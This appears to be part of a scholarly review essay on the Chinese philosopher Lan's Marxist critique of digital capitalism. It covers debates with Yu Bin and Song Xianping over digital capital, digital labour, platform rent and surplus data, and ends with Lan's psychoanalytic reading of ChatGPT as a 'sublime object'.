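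The reviewer says the book is probably the first in China to criticise digital capitalism systematically from a historical materialist perspective, and cites the articles' reception as evidence of wide influence. By April 2020, the Chinese journal database CNKI listed 29 citations for the 2018 article on the three concepts, 20 for the 2017 article and 12 for *从物化到数字化* ("From Reification to Digitisation"), which is about the theory of alienation. These counts are respectable for philosophy papers two or three years old. They show that specialists were reading Lan, but not whether those specialists agreed.

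The idea of a third form of capital did spread. In *历史唯物主义视阈中数字资本的异化及其扬弃*, on overcoming the alienation of digital capital, Liu Guixiang (2022) uses the same sequence of industrial, financial and digital capital, but looks to a "new subject" that people and technology form by shaping each other. The 2024 article *数字资本运行逻辑的马克思主义政治经济学解析*, on how digital capital operates, also places digital capital after industrial and financial capital. The sequence in these two works does not necessarily come from Lan.

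### Yu Bin's objection

Yu thinks that "digital capital" should not be an academic term. The article attributes the theory only to "some" people in its main text, but a footnote cites Lan's 2018 article. Yu argues that for Marx, capital is value that increases itself, and its kinds, such as money capital and commodity capital, differ by what they do in production and circulation. Marx never wrote of machine capital or cotton capital, because the material makes no difference. In Yu's view, a digital platform is simply constant capital, the part of capital spent on equipment and materials instead of wages. Yu also rejects "digital capitalism", comparing it to calling a stage of history "chemical-industry capitalism".

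Lan could answer that digital capital is defined by how it profits, which is by owning general data, and so has its own function. The Amazon example does not establish this, because merchants have always recommended goods to sell more of them, and Marx had a category for merchants' capital. Yu adds that Marx had already analysed how industrial capital comes to depend on merchants, so a platform's power over manufacturers is not new in kind either. Yu's argument is stronger on this point. To justify a third form, Lan would have to identify a way of profiting that merchants, lenders and landowners do not already use.

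Yu proposes "digital land" as a better idea, comparing those who control data to landowners. Data are the material that people work on, and the software that collects and processes them is the tool. Someone who controls access to the material can charge rent. If a seller earns more than its competitors by using a shopping platform, the platform can take part of the extra profit as a fee, much as a landowner charges more for fertile soil. A company may also offer a service free until people can hardly manage without it, then charge a monopoly price. The restaurant that pays for its place on the map is paying something very like rent. Yu's version keeps Lan's strongest point, that control of the data pool gives its owner power over others, without needing a new form of capital to explain it.

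Lan and Yu also disagree about economic crises. Lan suggested that recommendations based on cloud computing make capitalist production less blind and so reduce the risk of overproduction. Yu replied that overproduction comes from the production of surplus value, so better information cannot reduce the risk unless total surplus value falls. Each is right about a different problem, since good forecasts can stop a firm from making coats that nobody wants but do not raise the wages of people who want a coat and cannot afford one.

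Yu's remarks on ownership were a reply to other scholars, but they also bear on Lan's remedy. Yu points out that if drivers owned the data road cameras record about their speed, the police could not use the data to fine anyone for speeding. Yu also denies that a navigation company dispossesses drivers when it processes and sells the same data. The speeding example is not an objection to Lan, who wants a shared pool of data rather than private ownership of one's own traces. The navigation example is harder to answer, because Lan has to show that the company gains power over drivers even when it takes nothing they would otherwise have kept, and it has little power over a driver who can easily switch to another app.

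Yu also argues that platforms, like all capital, should belong to society as a whole and not only to their users. Lan would return the data network to the individuals who take part in it. But a map app also affects people who have never opened it, such as the residents of a quiet street it recommends as a short cut, and ownership by society would give them a say.

Xu Yanru (2025) makes an objection similar to Yu's in *当代西方左翼学者视域中的数字商品、数字劳动和数字资本*, criticising Western left-wing scholars for treating digital capital as an independent form, separate from the capital used in production and trade and from interest-bearing capital. Lan does not seem to have replied to Yu directly. In a later article, *A Critique of Digital Labor from the Perspective of Historical Materialism*, Lan still asks how data becomes capital, so the objection did not persuade Lan to drop the idea. But in *新封建主义及其历史奥秘* ("Neo-feudalism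 and Its Historical Mysteries", 2025), on the American political theorist Jodi Dean, Lan identifies the conversion of "cloud territory" into private property as the core of "neo-feudalism". This is much closer to Yu's idea of digital land than the 2018 theory was.

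## Digital labour and artificial intelligence in the later work

Lan proposed that people share general data, but it was unclear what a society would do with them. *人工智能与未来社会主义的可能性* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Possibility of a Future Socialism"), an article written no later than 2020, suggests one use. The Fudan review quotes its central question, which is whether people could use large-scale data collection, feedback and highly intelligent computation to simulate an ideal socialist outcome on an interface where they interact with AI. In the Chinese text printed in the review, the outcome seems to follow a "Chinese ideal", but the phrase is ungrammatical and probably a typing error.

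The question revives a twentieth-century dispute about economic planning. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that planners without market prices could not compare the costs of different ways of making things. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in a 1967 essay that a computer could solve the necessary equations in under a second. Friedrich Hayek had raised an objection in 1945 that was harder to answer. He argued that much of the relevant knowledge is local and changes daily, so planners never have the right figures to put into the equations. Platforms weaken this objection because they record small choices as people make them.

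Lan's proposal assumes that such records show what people need, but they omit what people want and cannot afford. The simulation would also need a goal, because a program can rank two plans only after someone has decided how to weigh, for example, shorter working hours against more housing. Lan's question leaves open who would decide this and how the simulation's results would be put into practice while companies own the factories and servers.

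In a later critique of digital labour, Lan describes planning of this kind on capitalist platforms. Growers use tens of thousands of online orders for white radishes from one area to decide how many to plant in the next cycle, and they follow the crop as it grows with data on sunlight, rain and soil nutrients. If capitalist platforms can do this, the computing is not socialist in itself. The difference between capitalist and socialist planning has to lie in who controls the data, and Lan's case for returning the data to users rests partly on the idea that users produce them.

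### When a click becomes labour

In his critique of digital labour, published in a Chinese journal of Marxist theory in 2021, Lan argues that no activity is labour by nature. In his view, a society's division of labour determines which activities count as labour, and the new criterion under digital capitalism is whether an activity yields data that a platform can extract and analyse.

Lan first rejects the view that digital labour is "immaterial". Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, the best-known defenders of that view, hold that the production of images, knowledge, emotions and relationships now leads the capitalist economy. Lan replies that playing a song on a phone depends on factories, ports and transport that have merely moved out of sight. Lan also considers the concept dated, tracing it to Negri's work on Fiat's automated assembly lines in the 1960s and 1970s. Those decades fit the Italian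 workers' movement better than the term, which Maurizio Lazzarato popularised in the 1990s.

Lan then turns to *The German Ideology*, where Marx and Engels imagine a communist society in which a person can hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon and criticise after dinner. He stresses the difference between their words for activity (*Tätigkeit*) and labour (*Arbeit*). A girl who makes a crown of flowers for herself is simply active. If she takes a job in a flower-crown workshop, the same movements become labour, which dictates the rest of her day and turns it into leisure. Capitalism goes further by measuring all labour on the single scale of money. On Lan's reading, communism would keep hunting, fishing and criticism without tying anyone to one of them.

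Lan also uses data to decide what counts as labour. Buying vegetables at a market in the 1980s was only consumption, but Lan counts ordering them online as digital labour because the order leaves data that can guide farming. Apple's assistant Siri can extract data when its user drives, looks for a restaurant or asks for a translation, but not from an accidental sneeze. Lan concludes that general data now play the role that "value in general" played in industrial capitalism.

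Lan says that this system turns users into "Data People", marionettes who keep leaving traces for it. Lan urges critics to examine what the screen hides, but does not advise users to hide from the system. The British scholar David W. Hill did this kind of criticism when he pointed out that Amazon's website conceals the production and delivery of its goods. Lan also extends Marx's mockery of economists for turning men into hats, adding that some economists now turn the hats into clicks.

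A definition of labour based on data is too broad to direct attention to warehouse work. Sleeping would become labour when a watch records it, and better sensors would add more activities. Lan could accept this, since the boundary of labour is supposed to move with history. But Lan also needs to distinguish a warehouse worker from a shopper, and the data criterion can't do this because both leave data, even though only the worker depends on the company for a living.

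### Song Xianping on the source of profit

Song Xianping (2022) keeps that distinction in *数据资本的利润来源及其极化效应* ("The Source of Data Capital's Profit and Its Polarising Effects"). Song argues that people who search, shop or call a taxi online are consumers of a service, not employees of the platform, and that consumption does not create value. Song treats the data traces they leave as only raw material.

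Engineers and analysts create value when they turn the traces into a product that someone will buy. Suppose a company uses up equipment and materials worth 100, pays its data workers 50, and ends up with a product worth 200. The workers have added 100 and received 50, and the other 50 is surplus value, the source of the profit. Because the added value comes from these workers, Song thinks users' time online is irrelevant. If people scroll for twice as long, the product's value stays the same unless producing it takes more work.

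Song's data workers include the people who label material for machine learning. Before software can tell a tumour from an eyeball in a medical scan, someone has to mark both in many images. Song lists labelling centres in poorer parts of China, from Hotan in Xinjiang to Bainiaohe in Guizhou, and notes that anyone who registers with Amazon's Mechanical Turk can take on such tasks. According to Song, preparing and engineering data takes more than 80 percent of the time in most AI projects.

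Song criticises foreign scholars who treat everything connected with data as a commodity, and unnamed works whose loose definitions of data capital weaken Marx's labour theory of value. Song does not name Lan, but Lan's definition of digital labour is open to the same complaint.

One of Lan's examples supports Song. Lan cites Marx's remark that a singer who sells her song on her own account is an unproductive worker, and explains it largely on the grounds that singing leaves no physical product. But Marx went on to say that the same singer becomes productive when an entrepreneur hires her to make money, although her singing still leaves no physical product. The test is whether the labour produces capital, and users whom nobody hires do not meet it, however much data they leave.

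Lan does not seem to have replied to Song, but an answer can be drawn from Lan's work. The 2021 article treats value and data as two different scales, and never clearly claims that a click creates value in Marx's sense. *Digital Scorched Earth and Surplus Data* (2023) also quotes Žižek's view that platforms "loot" users, whose position resembles that of slaves or women doing housework more than that of wage workers. A company can profit from what it takes without paying, even if the people it takes from have created no value. This defence would preserve the charge against platforms, but it would make the word "labour" much less important.

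Song's explanation also has a gap. Song sets monopoly aside when measuring the value of data, but then describes monopoly as the platforms' normal condition, counting 67 acquisitions by Facebook, 91 by Amazon and 214 by Google. Song mentions the "information rents" that a dominant platform can collect. In Marx's theory, such rents come from surplus value that workers produce, though not necessarily at the company that collects the rents. The two accounts are therefore compatible, since workers can produce the surplus while control of users' data helps determine who gets it.

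### From wages to prizes

Earlier in 2021, Lan's *Critique of Digital Capitalism and the Reconstruction of Proletarian Collectivity* examined why people exploited by platforms find it so hard to resist. Lan argues that digital capitalism breaks up the wage relationship that once held workers together, so the left has to build a collective in some other way.

The article opens with Francis Fukuyama's prediction that economic management would replace political struggle after the Cold War. Lan thinks Occupy Wall Street in 2011 and France's Yellow Vests from 2018 refuted it. The protesters called themselves "the 99%", a group that includes office workers, miners and small shopkeepers who share no workplace. Lan connects them with the "precariat", the economist Guy Standing's term for people without stable jobs, who may hand out advertisements one day and build up another player's video-game character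 the next.

Lan sees the wage as both a means of exploitation and a bond. It gave workers a fairly steady income when markets changed, and people with the same employer could form a union. Lan adopts Jodi Dean's idea that platforms replace wages with prizes. Millions of people upload videos in the hope of matching Li Ziqi, a Chinese video maker who earned large sums on YouTube. The platform gets all their work but pays very few of them. Dean found the same imbalance on Twitter, where the singer Katy Perry had 94 million followers and most users had no more than 200.

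The prize model describes video makers well, but not couriers or drivers, who have insecure incomes but are paid for each job instead of competing for a large prize. Song's account suits them better because algorithms assign their tasks and rank their performance, and payment by the piece pushes them to work longer.

Competition for attention also isolates people. Lan compares users to prisoners in the separate cells of Foucault's Panopticon, except that users enter their cells by choice. Algorithms sort users by opinion and show them views they already hold, so they mistake online agreement for a shared life. Lan contrasts this with the village in *Peach Blossom Spring*, a classical Chinese tale in which old and young live contentedly together, and says people now find such collective happiness hard to imagine.

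Hardt and Negri had hoped that communication networks would unite a "multitude" without central leadership, though by *Assembly* (2017) they accepted leadership for tactical purposes. Lan sides with Dean, who wants a Communist Party, and concludes that only such a party can unite these scattered individuals. Lan also cites Badiou, who illustrated how a revolt acquires a body with the armed detachment that Spartacus's slaves formed against the Roman cavalry. Badiou is weak support for a party, however, because he has long argued for "politics without party", including in *Metapolitics*, which Lan translated. The detachment shows that a revolt needs organisation, but unions and couriers' associations are also forms of organisation. Lan does not explain how a party would gather people who never meet at work.

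### Hope in unused data

By 2023, when his article on digital scorched earth appeared, Lan was a Young Scholar in the Ministry of Education's Changjiang Scholars Program. In the article, he argues that digital life uproots people, and that a way out may begin with the data that platforms store but do not use, rather than with a political party.

Lan starts with Martin Heidegger's description of a traveller who waits four hours for a train at a small station, counting the trees, drawing in the sand and repeatedly checking his watch. In Lan's reading, a traveller who usually hurries through sees the town only when the train doesn't come, because timetables and work reduce places to points on a route. Lan calls this experience "profound boredom", but in his lectures Heidegger used the station to illustrate a shallower kind, in which one particular thing bores us. He reserved the profound kind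 for boredom that has no such object.

Simone Weil described wage workers as uprooted, their attention fixed on small sums of money. Lan extends this idea to digital life by drawing on the American critic Jonathan Crary. In *24/7*, Crary argued that capitalism was invading even sleep, with drugs that might keep soldiers and workers awake for longer. His later *Scorched Earth* describes land that has lost its life and its capacity to recover. Lan acknowledges pollution and global warming but applies the image mainly to the internet, where people live as registered users and lose touch with their surroundings.

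The term "surplus data" comes from Lan's reading of the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler. Every online action, even an accidental click, leaves data, but Lan says that platforms analyse only a tiny fraction of it. The rest sits unexamined on servers. Foucault used forgotten records from the Bastille to challenge the accepted history of France, and Lan proposes a similar "archaeology" of surplus data. Platforms decide what users see, so users cannot carry out this archaeology just by looking harder. Lan therefore calls for "inter-objectivity", a direct exchange between data in which new algorithms intercept the algorithms that capital controls.

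Lan gives no example of such an algorithm, but delivery work could provide one. A company may record how long each courier waits outside restaurants and use the records only to rank couriers. Couriers could use the same records to show how many hours they wait without pay. The data would then have a meaning that the company had no reason to look for, as Lan hopes.

The couriers would still have to get the records. Foucault could read the Bastille papers because a public collection held them, but surplus data sit on servers that companies own. Companies may also find uses for data they now ignore. Song cites the view that every online signal, down to a small gesture while browsing, carries information, and machine learning is good at finding patterns in such material. The archaeology therefore needs the organisation and control over data that Lan had discussed earlier, and cannot replace them.

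Surplus data also create a problem for the 2021 definition of digital labour. If an activity is labour only when platforms use the data it produces, most online activity may not be labour.

### ChatGPT as a sublime object

In *ChatGPT 是否会吞噬我们的剩余快感* ("Will ChatGPT Swallow Our Surplus Enjoyment?"), Lan (2023) turns to generative AI and moves from political economy to psychoanalysis. Lan argues that people who debate ChatGPT give it a face and make it a "sublime object" instead of discussing the software itself. The term is Žižek's, for an ordinary thing to which people attach extraordinary power.

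The argument relies on Lacan's symbolic order, the system of language, rules and roles through which people become members of a society. To join it, they give up the hope of complete satisfaction, a loss that Lacan calls castration. Surplus enjoyment, a concept Lacan modelled on Marx's surplus value, is the pleasure they get from giving up that hope. Lan thinks that by treating ChatGPT as sublime, people accept this loss again and huddle inside the limits that the symbolic order sets for them.

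Lan compares the result to the fate of Oedipus, who fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it. The comparison suggests that people who arrange their lives around the fear of a superior machine may give it the authority they dread. As a way out, Lan proposes extending the idea of surplus enjoyment and imagining AI differently, on several levels of the symbolic order. But if people make AI a sublime object again, they also accept a new symbolic order and become the kind of subject that fits it.

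This claim is about human agency and what people project onto AI. It does not cover whether developers can control such systems or whether the systems could cause a catastrophe. It would apply almost unchanged to a much weaker chatbot, because the projection depends so little on what the software can do. An employer who replaces a translator with software changes the translator's life even if neither finds the software sublime.

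If we follow Lan's own advice to look behind the screen, we come back to the people who label data. Song argues that machine learning changes how companies make a profit but not where the profit comes from, because only living human labour creates value. Song also thought that machines could never rival purposeful human work, which now looks wrong. The argument about value does not depend on that prediction, since for Marx even a very capable machine is still something a capitalist owns and uses.

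Wen Xu (2025), in *对象化数智劳动* ("Objectified Digital-Intelligent Labour"), describes the data in large AI models as the accumulated product of past human labour, and sees a contradiction between the models' public role as infrastructure and the private monopolies that control them. This description of data fits a novel or a computer program better than a record of clicks, because someone worked to write the novel or program. It is also compatible with Song's theory of profit, which concerns the living labour that companies employ now. Novels and programs support Lan's proposal to share data more firmly than the record of an order for radishes does.
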